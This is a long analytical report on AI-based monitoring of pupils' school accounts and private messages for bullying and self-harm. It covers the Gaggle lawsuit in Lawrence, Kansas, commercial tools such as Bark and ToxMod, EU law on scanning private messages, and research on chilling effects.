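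On 14 August the principal of Lawrence High School, Quentin Rials, barred *The Budget* from reporting on the lawsuit. The school district's lawyer lifted the ban that afternoon, but the next day a teachers' union representative warned the editor that publishing could cost the paper's adviser her job. The pupils asked for an emergency order. Judge Kathryn Vratil of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas refused to issue one before the school district had responded, because she saw no exceptional circumstances to justify it (*Memorandum and Order*, 2025). She also noted that the school district had withdrawn the ban, that the pupils did not claim the union representative was acting on its behalf, and that state law already protected the adviser. The paper then published its story.

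The district denies that it censored anyone. It told the court that any limits on speech were reasonable and had an educational purpose, and that it needed monitoring to comply with the Children's Internet Protection Act. On the search claim, it argued that pupils cannot reasonably expect privacy on a platform the school provides, and that its searches were justified, consensual or made in response to emergencies. These arguments appear in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle* (2025).

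The privacy argument for monitoring has some force, because a school pays for the accounts and may be blamed if it overlooks a threat written in one of them. Cai cites an earlier case, *State v. Gaul*, in which a court upheld the scanning of emails on a school's servers because the school had told its students about it. The argument from consent is weaker, because a student who needs the account for schoolwork and cannot refuse the scan has not really agreed to it. The Lawrence Times' *Students allege open records violations in amended lawsuit* (2025) describes a father who asked for his son to be left out of the monitoring and learned, after writing to a long list of officials, that this was not an option.

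Cai also doubts that the federal internet law requires this much monitoring. The law requires schools that receive certain federal funds to block obscene material and monitor what minors do online, but Cai argues that Congress meant to keep harmful content away from children, not to authorise constant surveillance of their behaviour. Kautsch expects the outcome to depend on whether the district can show a close enough connection between its methods and pupils' safety. Under that test, a deleted portrait or a blocked email to a parent is harder to defend than an alert about suicide.

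### A new vendor and a fight over records

In October 2025 the district asked the court to dismiss much of the case, partly because it had stopped using Gaggle. It did not mention that it had already begun using a similar product, ManagedMethods. The contract cost $14,700 for the year, below the $20,000 that requires a board vote, and the district expected to save about $38,700 a year. *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (Lawrence Journal-World, 2025) describes a memo that limits the new monitoring to self-harm, violent or threatening content, and lewd or otherwise inappropriate images. The list does not include bullying without a threat, so the district may have stopped looking for it while still scanning every pupil's files.

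Vratil ruled on the district's request on 8 April 2026. She allowed the speech and search claims against the district to continue. She held that changing vendors had not ended the dispute because the district had otherwise not "ceased or altered their challenged behavior", as quoted in The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. She removed the school board and two administrators from the case. She also dismissed the graduates' requests for an order against the monitoring because the monitoring no longer affects them, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law* (2026). If all the younger plaintiffs also graduate before the case ends, nobody may be left who can ask the court to stop the monitoring.

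The same ruling dealt with a dispute over public records. On 30 October 2025, two student journalists had asked for documents about the change of vendor. Kansas law gives a public body three business days to produce records, explain a delay or refuse with reasons, but the district did none of these. Three months later it quoted a fee of $12,815, which included lawyers' time at $200 an hour. Vratil found that the district had broken the law and gave it until 13 April to respond properly, at no cost to the students.

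The Budget (2026) reports that eleven minutes before the deadline, the district's lawyers wrote that they had found nearly 27,000 potentially relevant items and would start sending documents the next day. The first batch arrived more than a day late, was marked confidential although no court had ordered this, and mistakenly revealed some pupils' email addresses.

The superintendent, Jeanice Swift, testified that the district had delayed partly to protect pupils' privacy and because it had never received such a broad request. The privacy concern was legitimate, but the law allows a public body to black out sensitive details and release the rest. In June Vratil found that the district had not acted in good faith and called its response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*.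 In July she set the amount at $112,425 in lawyers' fees and $1,055 in costs, according to the paper's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026). The total is nearly eight times what the district agreed to pay for a year of ManagedMethods.

The pupils have therefore won the dispute over access to records, but the court has not yet decided whether the monitoring itself is constitutional. At the end of September, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) gave January 2027 as the date of the jury trial.

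Outsiders may not be able to get such records from other districts. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which litigates for free speech, asked a Texas district about its use of AI to monitor school laptops and tablets. The district withheld important information, saying that state law exempted it from disclosure. The institute sued in March 2025, and a year later the trial court ruled for the district, according to the case page for *Knight Institute v. Grapevine-Colleyville Independent School District*. The Associated Press could calculate a false alarm rate for Lawrence only because the district had recorded the outcome of each alert and somebody obtained the data. Lurye notes that the companies keep such figures to themselves.

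### Fourteen companies

Gaggle is one of many companies that offer to monitor pupils online. O'Daffer and Bloss (2025) found 14 such companies by searching a database of government purchases and an index of educational technology. Two people then read each company's website and recorded how the company described its service.

| Feature the company advertises | Companies out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring around the clock, including outside school | 12 |
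| Flagging by AI | 10 |
| A second check by human reviewers | 6 |
| Crisis response by the company's own staff, who may call the police | 2 |

The table shows what companies advertise, and some may do more or less than that. Gaggle seems to be among the more careful ones because it uses human review, which fewer than half of the companies mention. Even with that review, two thirds of its alerts in Lawrence were non-issues. A school that buys a service without human review has to do all the checking itself or act on whatever the software flags.

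Monitoring outside school hours affects poorer pupils more. EFF points out that a teenager whose family can afford a laptop may do personal things on it without logging in to a school account. Poorer pupils often have only the school's device and use it for everything, so the school sees more of their lives. This exposes them to more false alarms, but it also makes the software more likely to detect when one of them is in trouble.

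### Punishment for a joke

EFF wrote its brief in *Merrill v. Marana Unified School District*, a case about jokes deleted from an email draft. N.M., a high school student in Arizona, was at home before school when his mother advised him to talk to his English teacher about a bad grade. He began an email to the teacher on his school laptop, typing several jokes and deleting each one. In the last, which he read aloud to his mother, he threatened to shoot up the school unless he got a better grade. Gaggle captured the joke, and the principal phoned in less than an hour. The school suspended N.M. despite his mother's explanation and his spotless record. *Public Schools' Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026) recounts the case and argues that the school punished him for showing restraint, since he had thought better of the joke and erased it.

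The legal question is whether writing on a school laptop or account counts as speech at school. In *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021), the US Supreme Court told courts to be more sceptical when schools regulate pupils' off-campus speech, because a school that controls speech both on and off campus controls everything a pupil says. EFF argues that this protection disappears for anyone who uses a school account at home if such accounts always count as "on campus". Aaron Baumann, who teaches at Arizona State University law school's First Amendment Clinic, told FOX 10 that schools can punish off-campus threats only if they are credible (*Family sues Marana school district over never-sent email*). The case was still before a trial court when Dunn wrote in September 2026.

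Few people would want a principal to ignore a message about shooting up a school. But phoning the mother was enough to find out what had happened, and the suspension came after that call. A weak alert can justify asking questions, but schools need much stronger evidence than the software can provide before they punish a student.

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school account. They teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, which she isn't. When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her mother and the family's lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20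 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

Her mother called the joke wrong and stupid but blamed technology that picks up words without their context. State law probably mattered as much, because Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, which leaves little time to ask what a message meant. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school had not used the software as the company intended, and he wished it had treated the joke as "a teachable moment". The distinction between intended and actual use is fair, but Gaggle sells its alerts to schools that have to follow such laws.

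Alerts about self-harm can also lead to involuntary psychiatric evaluations. In Polk County, Florida, officers reported nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years and 72 cases, about one for every seven alerts, in which authorities sent a pupil to hospital for such an evaluation. This may have saved some of these pupils' lives. But a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember the evaluation as traumatic and damaging, so even a correct alert can do harm.

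### Pupils outed to adults

When Bryan and Lurye asked the school district in Vancouver, Washington, what kind of content its Gaggle software flagged, officials sent links to almost 3,500 screenshots, not realising that anyone could open them without a password. The screenshots showed the names of pupils who had written about depression, eating disorders, addiction and bullying. One had asked a search engine why her boyfriend hit her.

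At least six of the pupils had written about being gay or transgender or about struggling with their gender. The alerts may have outed them to school officials, though the reporters could not tell from a screenshot whether the adults already knew. One gay teenager had described homophobic parents in an online diary. The risk of outing is serious because the district contacts parents immediately in about half of alerts, according to the Vancouver counsellor.

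In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ advocate told the school board that a Gaggle alert about self-harm had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. Even if the alert identified a real danger, it may have made the pupil less safe at home. Another Durham pupil wrote about something private for a mental health assignment after a teacher promised confidentiality. The teacher did not know that the school was testing Gaggle, which passed the writing on to officials. The board stopped using the software in 2023.

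On Nissenbaum's account of privacy, these disclosures are wrong even if the district owns the account and nobody outside it sees the file, because the pupil wrote for a teacher or in a diary and the information went to a company, an administrator and perhaps a parent. After the Vancouver leak, Gaggle began requiring a login to view screenshots older than 72 hours. The company says the links have to stay open until then so that staff who receive an alert at night can respond quickly. The login requirement reduces the risk from a leaked link, but it does not change who receives an alert about a gay teenager.

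### Whether monitoring prevents harm

Districts say the alerts save lives. Lewis said so within weeks of the launch in Lawrence and again in 2024, and officials there credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Counsellors elsewhere describe pupils whose families had no idea anything was wrong. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle school pupil who may have been a victim of trafficking used the monitoring to ask for help, knowing that staff would read the messages. A counsellor in Vancouver says even a false alarm can be useful, because it gives her a reason to meet a pupil she might not otherwise have met.

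These accounts deserve serious consideration because an error rate does not capture what staff learn when they find a child in danger. But staff cannot know what would have happened without the alert, or how many pupils stopped writing about their troubles because they expected someone to read what they wrote.

Gaggle claims to have saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, a figure that EFF calls shaky because the company designed the measure. A rough calculation supports the criticism. If 10 in every 100,000 monitored pupils die by suicide each year, which is probably too high for a group that includes young children, there would be 600 deaths a year among 6 million pupils. Gaggle's figure amounts to at least 965 lives saved a year, so the number of deaths would have been more than two and a half times as high without the software. The company is more likely to be counting pupils who seemed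 to be in danger, many of whom would have survived anyway.

Bryan and Lurye found no independent research showing that the monitoring software measurably reduced suicide or violence. They cite a 2023 study by the research organisation RAND, which found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. O'Daffer and Bloss also point to a lack of research on whether the services work.

This gap in the evidence does not show that monitoring fails. At the rate assumed above, a district with 10,000 pupils would expect one suicide a year, so a year or two without any would not show that the software had prevented one. Researchers would have to compare many similar districts, preferably ones that adopted the software at different times. Bullying should be easier to study because it is much more common. A few hundred pupils in each school could report how often classmates bullied them before and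 after monitoring began, provided the software did not scan their answers.

Such a study would also have to consider who responds to the alerts. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author of the RAND study, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts will not improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors. In Lawrence, Gordon-Ross noted that state law requires a parent's consent before a mental health evaluation, so staff could do little about some alerts until they had reached the family. Vancouver pays Gaggle $328,036 for three school years, roughly the cost of one more counsellor. The most useful study would therefore compare schools that bought the software with schools that spent the same money on counsellors.

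## Scanning private messages and voice chat

The Lawrence school district could argue that it owned the accounts it searched, but a group chat on a child's own phone belongs to the people in it. A lot of bullying happens in these chats because teachers can't see them. Software that looks for this bullying has to read or listen to conversations that the participants thought were private.

### What children in Ireland thought

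For *Co-Designing Artificial Intelligence-Based Cyberbullying Interventions on Social Media with Children*, Milosevic, Verma and colleagues asked 59 children in Ireland aged 12 to 17 what they thought of automated cyberbullying detection. Between May and August 2021, the team, based mainly at Dublin City University, interviewed 15 children individually and the rest in six groups. They showed the children mock-ups of TikTok, Instagram and Trill, an anonymous sharing app. In each mock-up, AI detected bullying before anyone had reported it.

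| What happens in the mock-up | What the software reads | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A girl gets mean comments on her TikTok video | Public comments | Tells her without showing her the comments, and offers to alert a helper she has chosen or people who saw the post |
| Three girls on Instagram tag a fourth in a photo of an event they left her out of | Faces in the photo and the three girls' private chat | Asks her whether she wants to report the post or contact her helper |
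| A post tags a boy and attracts abusive comments | The post and comments | Offers to report it to his school's official account, and makes the bully's posts less visible for a month |
| Someone on Trill sends homophobic abuse | Private messages | Blocks the sender automatically and offers the target a helper |

Most children said at first that they would welcome AI working in the background to catch bullying, but many had second thoughts when the interviewers raised privacy. The researchers use words such as "most" and do not give counts. The children wanted to be able to opt in and out, and several also wanted a person to review what the software found. One 12-year-old boy expected a robot to glance at a comment and decide within seconds, but thought a human reviewer who had been bullied herself might understand.

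The children worried much more about scanning of private messages, especially on WhatsApp, than of public comments. A smaller group took the opposite view. A 16-year-old girl said direct messages were the right place to look because she would send a nasty message there rather than post it as a comment. According to *Leveraging AI-Based Interventions to Address Cyberbullying among Children* (2022), a conference paper on the same study, some children assumed that platforms already monitored private messages. One 16-year-old boy had not assumed this, and said he would now think twice about what he wrote even in private.

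The children also expected the software to make mistakes. A group of girls aged 16 and 17 pointed out that "you look massive", a compliment in Dublin slang, could come across as "you look fat". Others feared that a false alarm would start a quarrel between friends who had only been joking. Many found it creepy that software could recognise the absent girl's face, though some accepted it because the purpose was to stop bullying.

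These answers are better evidence of what children worry about than of how many would agree to be scanned. Meta paid for part of the research, and the ethics committee required a parent to be nearby during the online interviews, which may have made some children more agreeable. The girls in the school groups were the most critical. The researchers could not recruit any children who openly identified as LGBTQ, although such children have more to fear from bullies and from an alert that outs them. Children's approval didn't mean they would use the system. Many liked the idea of a chosen helper but said they would be embarrassed to need one or would worry about burdening a friend.

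### The rights at stake

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to protection from violence and abuse (Article 19), which covers bullying. It also gives them rights to privacy (Article 16) and freedom of expression (Article 13), and a right to have their views taken seriously in matters that affect them (Article 12). In 2021 the UN committee that oversees the treaty issued General Comment No. 25, which explains how these rights apply online.

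The general comment does not rule out monitoring, but it states that digital surveillance of children should not be routine, indiscriminate, or carried out without the child's knowledge or a right to object. Whoever monitors should use the least intrusive means that will work. Parents' monitoring should be proportionate and take account of the child's growing maturity, so checks that suit a nine-year-old may be wrong for a sixteen-year-old.

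The Irish children independently asked for much the same when they said they wanted to know about the software and be able to refuse it. That would satisfy the right to object, but bullies could refuse too. An opt-in system would mostly scan the messages of children who have nothing to hide or who already want help. If it also scanned the messages those children receive, it could still catch a bully who had refused, but only by scanning that bully's messages without consent.

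### Bark and the parent's phone

Bark is an American app that monitors a child's texts, emails and social media accounts for signs of bullying, self-harm, sexual content and other dangers. A parent installs it and connects the child's accounts. When Bark flags something, it normally sends the parent an alert with an excerpt rather than the whole conversation, and the parent decides what to do.

Sending parents only excerpts from flagged messages is more private than having them scroll through everything, which is the realistic alternative in many families. The company's software still has to process every message, though, and an excerpt can reveal a great deal. A girl who tells a friend that classmates call her a lesbian may set off an accurate bullying alert, and her parents may then ask whether it is true.

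Bark can monitor more on Android phones than on iPhones because Android gives an app more access to what other apps display. Apple's system isolates apps from one another, so on iPhones Bark has relied largely on scanning backups, which gives less complete coverage and slower alerts. A parent who receives no alerts may conclude that nothing is wrong when the bullying is happening in an app that Bark cannot monitor.

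Bark publishes large yearly totals of messages analysed and problems found, but these can't show how often it is wrong, because a flagged joke counts as a problem found. Working out a false alarm rate like the one for Gaggle in Lawrence would mean asking parents about their alerts, and even they may not know whether their child was joking.

To find out whether the app reduces bullying, researchers would need to offer it to a random half of a group of willing families and then, some months later, ask the children in both halves how often others had bullied them. Simply comparing children with and without the app would mislead, because parents are more likely to install it when they are already worried.

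### ToxMod and Call of Duty

Voice chat in games lasts only as long as the match, so a player who reports abuse afterwards often has no evidence. ToxMod, made by the American company Modulate, monitors voice chat during the match. Activision, the publisher of *Call of Duty*, began testing it in North America in August 2023 and extended it that November to most of the world outside Asia.

ToxMod first picks out stretches of conversation that seem likely to contain abuse, then analyses them more closely, considering tone and other players' reactions as well as words. Modulate has said, for example, that it treats a racial slur as more serious if it clearly upsets other players than if it appears to be reclaimed and passes naturally in conversation. This is an advantage over a classifier that processes only one line of text, but the system cannot detect a reaction from a target who has learned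 to stay silent.

The software sends Activision a report with the type of abuse and its severity. Activision, not the software, decides on a penalty under rules that allow trash talk but forbid harassment and hate speech. The company told players that it records voice chat for moderation. Players who object can turn voice chat off, but then they can't coordinate by voice with their teammates.

In January 2024 Activision reported that the number of players exposed to severe voice abuse had fallen by about half since the November launch. This is encouraging, but the company measured it itself, and the fall could have other causes. The people who play a new game in its first weeks differ from those still playing in January, and some players may have moved their conversations to an outside service such as Discord. If the software does the counting, the figure also leaves out abuse it doesn't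 recognise, and would fall if players learned to insult each other in ways it misses.

A more convincing test would measure abuse through player surveys rather than ToxMod's own data. Activision could turn on enforcement in some regions before others and compare survey responses between them. It would also have to publish how many penalties it reversed on appeal, because abuse could fall even if Activision punished many players wrongly.

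### Servers, phones and encryption

A messaging service without end-to-end encryption can read the messages that pass through its servers, which makes scanning easy. The company can run a large model, compare messages from many accounts and notice when ten people bully one child. But a dishonest employee or an intruder could use the same access to read private messages, and a government could order the company to hand them over.

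End-to-end encryption prevents companies from scanning messages on their servers. The sender's phone encrypts each message and only the recipient's phone has the key, so the company cannot read what its servers pass on. It may still see who messages whom and when, but this is little help in detecting bullying. For example, twelve classmates who all message the same girl at midnight may be bullying her or wishing her a happy birthday.

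Software that scans encrypted chats has to run on a user's phone, where it can check a message before it is encrypted or after it is decrypted. This is known as client-side scanning. Monitoring apps such as Bark also get around encryption by running on the phone, but at a parent's request rather than the messaging company's.

Privacy depends more on who learns the result of a scan than on where the scan takes place. If the phone only warns its owner about an abusive message, nobody else learns of it. If the phone reports the message to a company, encryption still stops outsiders from reading it in transit, but the sender can no longer rely on it reaching only the recipient. Critics of client-side scanning also worry that a government could later order companies to use the same software to look for other content.

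Scanning on the phone can also be less accurate, because a phone has less computing power than a data centre and usually runs a smaller model. In the tests by Sabadin and colleagues, the small version of Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged more harmless English sentences than the large one. Better phones and more efficient models may narrow that gap.

Bullying is also harder to scan for than known images of child sexual abuse. Companies find those images by computing a digital fingerprint of each picture, called a hash, and comparing it with a list of hashes from verified material. This does not require analysing what the picture shows, and unrelated pictures almost never match. No such list can exist for bullying because the same sentence can be abusive in one chat and affectionate in another, so the software has to interpret every message.

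### Better judgement needs more reading

A classifier that reads one message at a time intrudes less than one that reads the whole conversation, but it makes more mistakes. In the Irish study's exclusion scene, the photograph alone doesn't show what the three girls meant by the tag, but their private chat does. The girl the software is meant to protect is not in that chat, so the system would have to read three people's messages on behalf of someone they were not talking to.

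Human review further reduces privacy. The system with 8% precision in the earlier example raises about 12 flags for each real case. If reviewers read the 50 surrounding messages before deciding on each flag, they read about 600 messages per real case, roughly 550 of them from conversations without bullying.

A reviewer who reads the messages around a flagged one will probably clear most of the harmless cases, so reading more protects people from wrongful punishment but also invades their privacy. One compromise is to let software read the context and show a person only the cases that still look serious. Another is to review a conversation only after someone in it asks for help, which requires far less reading but misses children who never ask.

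### The other people in the chat

A parent who installs a monitoring app on a child's phone also exposes the messages of everyone who writes to that child. Donating private messages for research raises a similar problem, but monitoring continues for as long as the app runs, and the results go to an adult who may know the other children.

The effect grows quickly with the size of the group. Suppose that 5% of children have such an app and that they are spread evenly. A child without one who chats with a single friend has a 5% chance that the friend's phone is monitored. In a class chat with 24 other members, the chance that at least one phone is monitored is

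1 − 0.95^24 ≈ 71%

Most children in class chats would then have their messages scanned, though 95% of families had never chosen it. They would usually have no way of knowing.

A monitoring app passes a child's messages to a parent without the child deciding to share them. The usual justification is that anyone who sends a message takes the risk that the recipient will show it to someone. But a girl who shows her mother a cruel message, which is not wrong, has read it, knows who sent it and has chosen to show it. The app can also pass on a friend's confession that the girl would have kept to herself. In Nissenbaum's terms, a confession shared under the norms of friendship has then reached a parent under the norms of supervision.

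Telling the other members of a chat that software is scanning it would be a modest improvement. The chat could display a notice, as some services do when someone records a video call. Some children would move to another app, and bullies would probably be the first to leave, but the remaining members would at least know who might read what they write.

### What European law allows

The European Union's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 forbids anyone other than the users to listen to, store or intercept their communications without their consent, unless a law specifically permits it. Since December 2020 the directive has covered messaging apps and web-based email as well as telephone companies. It therefore limits what a provider may do with private chats, while public posts fall mainly under other rules.

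The EU has made one temporary exception to the duty of confidentiality for scanning by messaging companies. The European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) lets providers scan messages voluntarily, but only to find, report and remove child sexual abuse material and to detect the solicitation of children. Scanning private messages for bullying is not covered by the exception, so the ordinary duty of confidentiality still applies to it.

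Cyberbullying and child sexual abuse material can overlap. If a boy shares a sexual picture of a 14-year-old classmate in a group chat, he may be bullying her, but the picture can also count as child sexual abuse material, and a provider may scan for it on that ground. The provider has no such permission to scan for a rumour about her or a campaign to exclude her. The part of the law on solicitation is also little help against bullying, because it refers to an offence that adults commit against children, and most bullies are other children.

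Even if lawmakers added bullying to the list of purposes, the exception's conditions would be hard to meet. Software that scans text under the exception may detect patterns that point to abuse but must not be able to "deduce the substance of the content". For solicitation, it must rely on indicators such as a difference in age, but classmates are usually the same age. A program also cannot tell teasing from cruelty without some analysis of what the messages mean.

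The exception also excludes audio, so it could not cover software that scans voice chat. A game company might argue that the rules on messaging services do not apply because its chat is only a minor feature of the game. Whether that is true would depend on how the chat works. The company would still need a legal ground under the GDPR to process players' voices.

The law also excludes conversations to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be applied" cover messages that a phone has not yet encrypted, which rules out the obvious form of client-side scanning.

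Lawmakers were divided even over this exception. An earlier version was due to expire in April 2026, and in March the European Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, according to its *Child sexual abuse online* (2026). Providers then had no EU exception for almost four months. Governments pushed the text through a second reading, in which opponents needed 360 votes, an absolute majority of all members, to reject it. Opponents won the vote by 314 to 276 but fell short of that threshold, according to EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026), a timeline by a digital rights network that campaigned against the law. The new exception has applied since 31 July 2026 and ends on 3 April 2028.

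One failed amendment would have banned scanning for grooming, which, like scanning for bullying, requires software to judge a conversation and not just match a picture. EDRi reports that members voted 346 to 254 for the ban, so it failed only because of the higher threshold. Since most voting members opposed scanning private conversations for grooming, they seem unlikely to allow it for insults between classmates.

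Negotiators are also working on a permanent law against child sexual abuse. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Tomas Rudl, 2026) reports that Parliament wants to limit scanning to known material and particular users, with a judge's approval, while the member states and the Commission want broader powers. Encrypted messages are provisionally outside the law's scope, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), and the next round of talks is due on 8 December. Whatever the negotiators agree, the law will not make general scanning for bullying lawful, because it is about child sexual abuse.

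Providers might still be able to rely on consent, but the directive refers to the consent of the "users concerned". On a strict reading, a provider would need consent from everyone in a class chat, including the bully.

### Reporting instead of scanning

In its plan against cyberbullying, the European Commission notes that bullying also happens on channels closed to the public and says AI may help detect it, but does not propose that providers scan private messages for bullying. The Commission also calls for better technology to keep bullying away from children on online platforms, through guidelines under the Digital Services Act, but that law's rules for platforms mainly concern content that users share publicly.

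For private messages, the plan relies on victims to report bullying. The Commission wants every member state to offer an app, modelled on France's 3018 service, that lets children contact a helpline, store evidence safely and be referred to the police, their school or child protection services. Platforms could build it into their own reporting tools. The rollout was to begin in the second half of 2026, and the Commission plans to review progress in 2029.

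Letting children share messages with a helpline avoids most of the problems of scanning. The child has already received the message and chooses whether to share it, encryption is no obstacle, and the helpline can ask what happened before and who else was involved. It also avoids searching people's messages for a problem that may not exist. However, many victims tell no one, as the specialists surveyed by Van Royen and colleagues pointed out, and several of the Irish children said they would rather deal with bullying alone.

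A good reporting tool may lower that barrier. Milosevic and colleagues describe an earlier Facebook project that offered children ready-made messages to send to a friend or to the person who had upset them. About a quarter of the children used it, and 90% of those wrote to the person they had a problem with. More than a third of the people who had posted something hurtful then deleted it, without any software scanning private conversations. However, Facebook itself presented these results, and a child who fears a bully is less likely to write to him than one who has fallen out with a friend.

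## Whether monitoring or harassment silences people more

Both monitoring and bullying can silence people. If automated detection enables more bullied people to speak than it deters others from speaking, protecting free speech is a reason to use it. Critics of monitoring usually assume that it silences more people than it helps to speak, but neither side has much direct evidence.

### Two explanations of the chilling effect

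The standard legal account of chilling effects is Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). It describes people who know that what they want to say is lawful but fear that a court will decide otherwise. Because courts make mistakes and even a successful defense costs money, cautious speakers avoid lawful remarks that resemble unlawful ones. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court worried that critics of officials would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" if they had to prove every factual claim.

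Schauer distinguished the chilling effect from the deterrence that a law intends. A rule meant to stop bullies from posting threats chills lawful speech if it also stops friends from posting jokes.

On this account, people post a harmless message if it is worth more to them than the chance that someone will misjudge it multiplied by the harm that would follow. Suppose a pupil thinks the school's software flags 1% of jokes, and that she would give up 50 jokes to avoid an interview with the principal. The risk of posting a joke is then as bad as losing half a joke, so she posts it. If a flag leads to suspension, which she would give up 500 jokes to avoid, the risk is as bad as losing five jokes, and she keeps quiet.

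Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, doubts that people weigh costs and benefits as the theory assumes. He cites experiments in which they seldom do, and research showing that most don't know the law well enough to try. He argues instead that people who are unsure how to behave conform to the local norm, and do so more closely when they think someone is watching. They may fall silent or write something blander or more agreeable than what they really think. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022), a study of Hong Kong's National Security Law, also defines self-censorship broadly, to include falsifying one's views as well as withholding them.

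The two explanations suggest different remedies. If Schauer is right, a school can reduce the chilling effect by making fewer errors and punishing less. If Penney is right, monitoring can change what pupils write even when nobody is punished, and it does so most when they don't know who is watching or why. A school that tells pupils only that it monitors their accounts "for safety" would then make the problem worse.

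Penney's theory also covers abuse. Threats from other users frighten people, and they are personal and immediate, which is when deterrence works best. Norton (2025), in *Fear and Free Speech*, likewise argues that people speak less when they fear either government punishment or violence from another speaker.

Penney also uses conformity to explain why some people join in bullying, since newcomers to a hostile group may copy its behavior. This is plausible, but a theory that can explain silence, politeness and abuse is hard to disprove unless it predicts which norm people will follow.

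### The problem of measuring what nobody wrote

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) quotes the privacy scholar Daniel Solove on why chilling effects are hard to prove. People's own word is weak evidence because anyone can claim to have been silenced, but other evidence often doesn't exist.

Researchers have observed what people do before and after a change, asked people what they have done, and asked what they would do in an imagined situation. Answers about imagined situations are the least reliable. Many studies have found that people express more concern about privacy than their behaviour reflects, a mismatch known as the privacy paradox.

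Studies that use observed behaviour to measure chilling effects need a comparison group, as do studies of whether monitoring prevents harm. A study in schools would also have to distinguish the harmless messages pupils withheld from the insults they withheld, since the system is meant to prevent insults.

### Wikipedia readers after the Snowden leaks

The best-known study of observed behaviour, by Penney, concerns reading. In June 2013, newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden that revealed mass internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Penney examined whether people then avoided Wikipedia articles that might interest the authorities. He chose 48 articles matching terrorism-related keywords on a government list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totalled over 81 million.

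Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before the revelations to 2.25 million afterwards, or 19%. Because an existing decline could explain a lower average, Penney also fitted separate trend lines to the two periods:

views = starting level + (a × month) + b after June 2013 + (c × months since June 2013) + error

Here *a* is the monthly trend before the revelations, *b* is the immediate change in views, and *c* is the change in the trend. He excluded the article on Hamas, which had a surge in page views during two wars in Gaza. Total views of the other 47 articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month. After the revelations, they fell immediately by about 694,000 and then declined by about 26,000 a month.

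Penney compared this with articles that readers had less reason to avoid.

| Articles | Estimated immediate fall in views | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 47 on terrorism | 24% | Yes |
| The 30 on terrorism that raised most privacy concerns | 26% | Yes |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related topics | 19% | No |
| 34 on infrastructure | 2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | Yes |

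Much of the fall was therefore not specific to terrorism. If the general decline of 15% also affected the terrorism articles, the chilling effect could explain about 10 percentage points of their fall. The security articles are an awkward comparison because they also fell by 19%, although that fall was not statistically significant. When Penney corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, it shrank to 7%, while the fall for the 30 sensitive articles stayed at 25%. The correction strengthens his conclusion, but the size of the contrast depends on the model.

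The result later became evidence in a lawsuit against the NSA by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The US Justice Department hired the statistician Alan Salzberg to examine it. Salzberg (2019) objected in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* that total views of the articles had peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the leaks became public. Penney's model could not detect this because it allowed for only one break, in June. Salzberg suggested the Boston Marathon bombing as a possible reason for the April peak, which is plausible because the articles were about terrorism. He also found no long-term decline when he extended the data to 2018.

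Salzberg was working for the defendant, but the objection about timing is serious, and anyone can check it against the monthly counts. A second problem, which affects the long-term trend, is that the study counted only desktop views at a time when readers were moving to phones. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) pointed this out, though it praised the study's care.

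A smaller effect seems more credible. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that Google searches in 41 countries for terms likely to get someone into trouble with the government fell by about 4% after the leaks. The two studies share an event and a method, so they aren't fully independent. They also measure what people looked up, not what they said to each other, and teenagers don't fear a head teacher in the same way that adults fear a spy agency. The studies are most relevant to school software that scans searches, where a pupil might avoid looking up "self-harm" for fear of getting into trouble.

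### What people say about being watched

For his next study, *Internet Surveillance, Regulation, and Chilling Effects Online* (2017), Penney asked more than 1,200 American internet users how they would react to a law against cyberbullying, surveillance by the government or a company, and a legal notice sent to them personally over something they had posted. Personal notices and government surveillance had the strongest effects, and women and younger people were more likely to say they would hold back.

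The law against cyberbullying had a weaker effect, and some of the women's answers suggested that it would make them more willing to share things online. Citron and Penney (2019) build on this idea in *When Law Frees Us to Speak*, arguing that abuse need not silence its targets and that a law can encourage them to speak as well as deter abusers. The survey is useful because the same people answered questions about both protection and surveillance. But it recorded only what they expected to do, and a law that punishes proven bullying differs from software that scans everyone's messages to find it.

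The ranking is still useful to schools. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), a mathematical model of how people respond to an authority that watches and punishes them, interprets the personal notices as credible threats of severe punishment. An alert that brings a pupil to the principal's office is more like such a notice than a general rule in the school handbook. The pupil's friends will hear about it too, and Penney found that people also expected to hold back when someone they knew received a notice.

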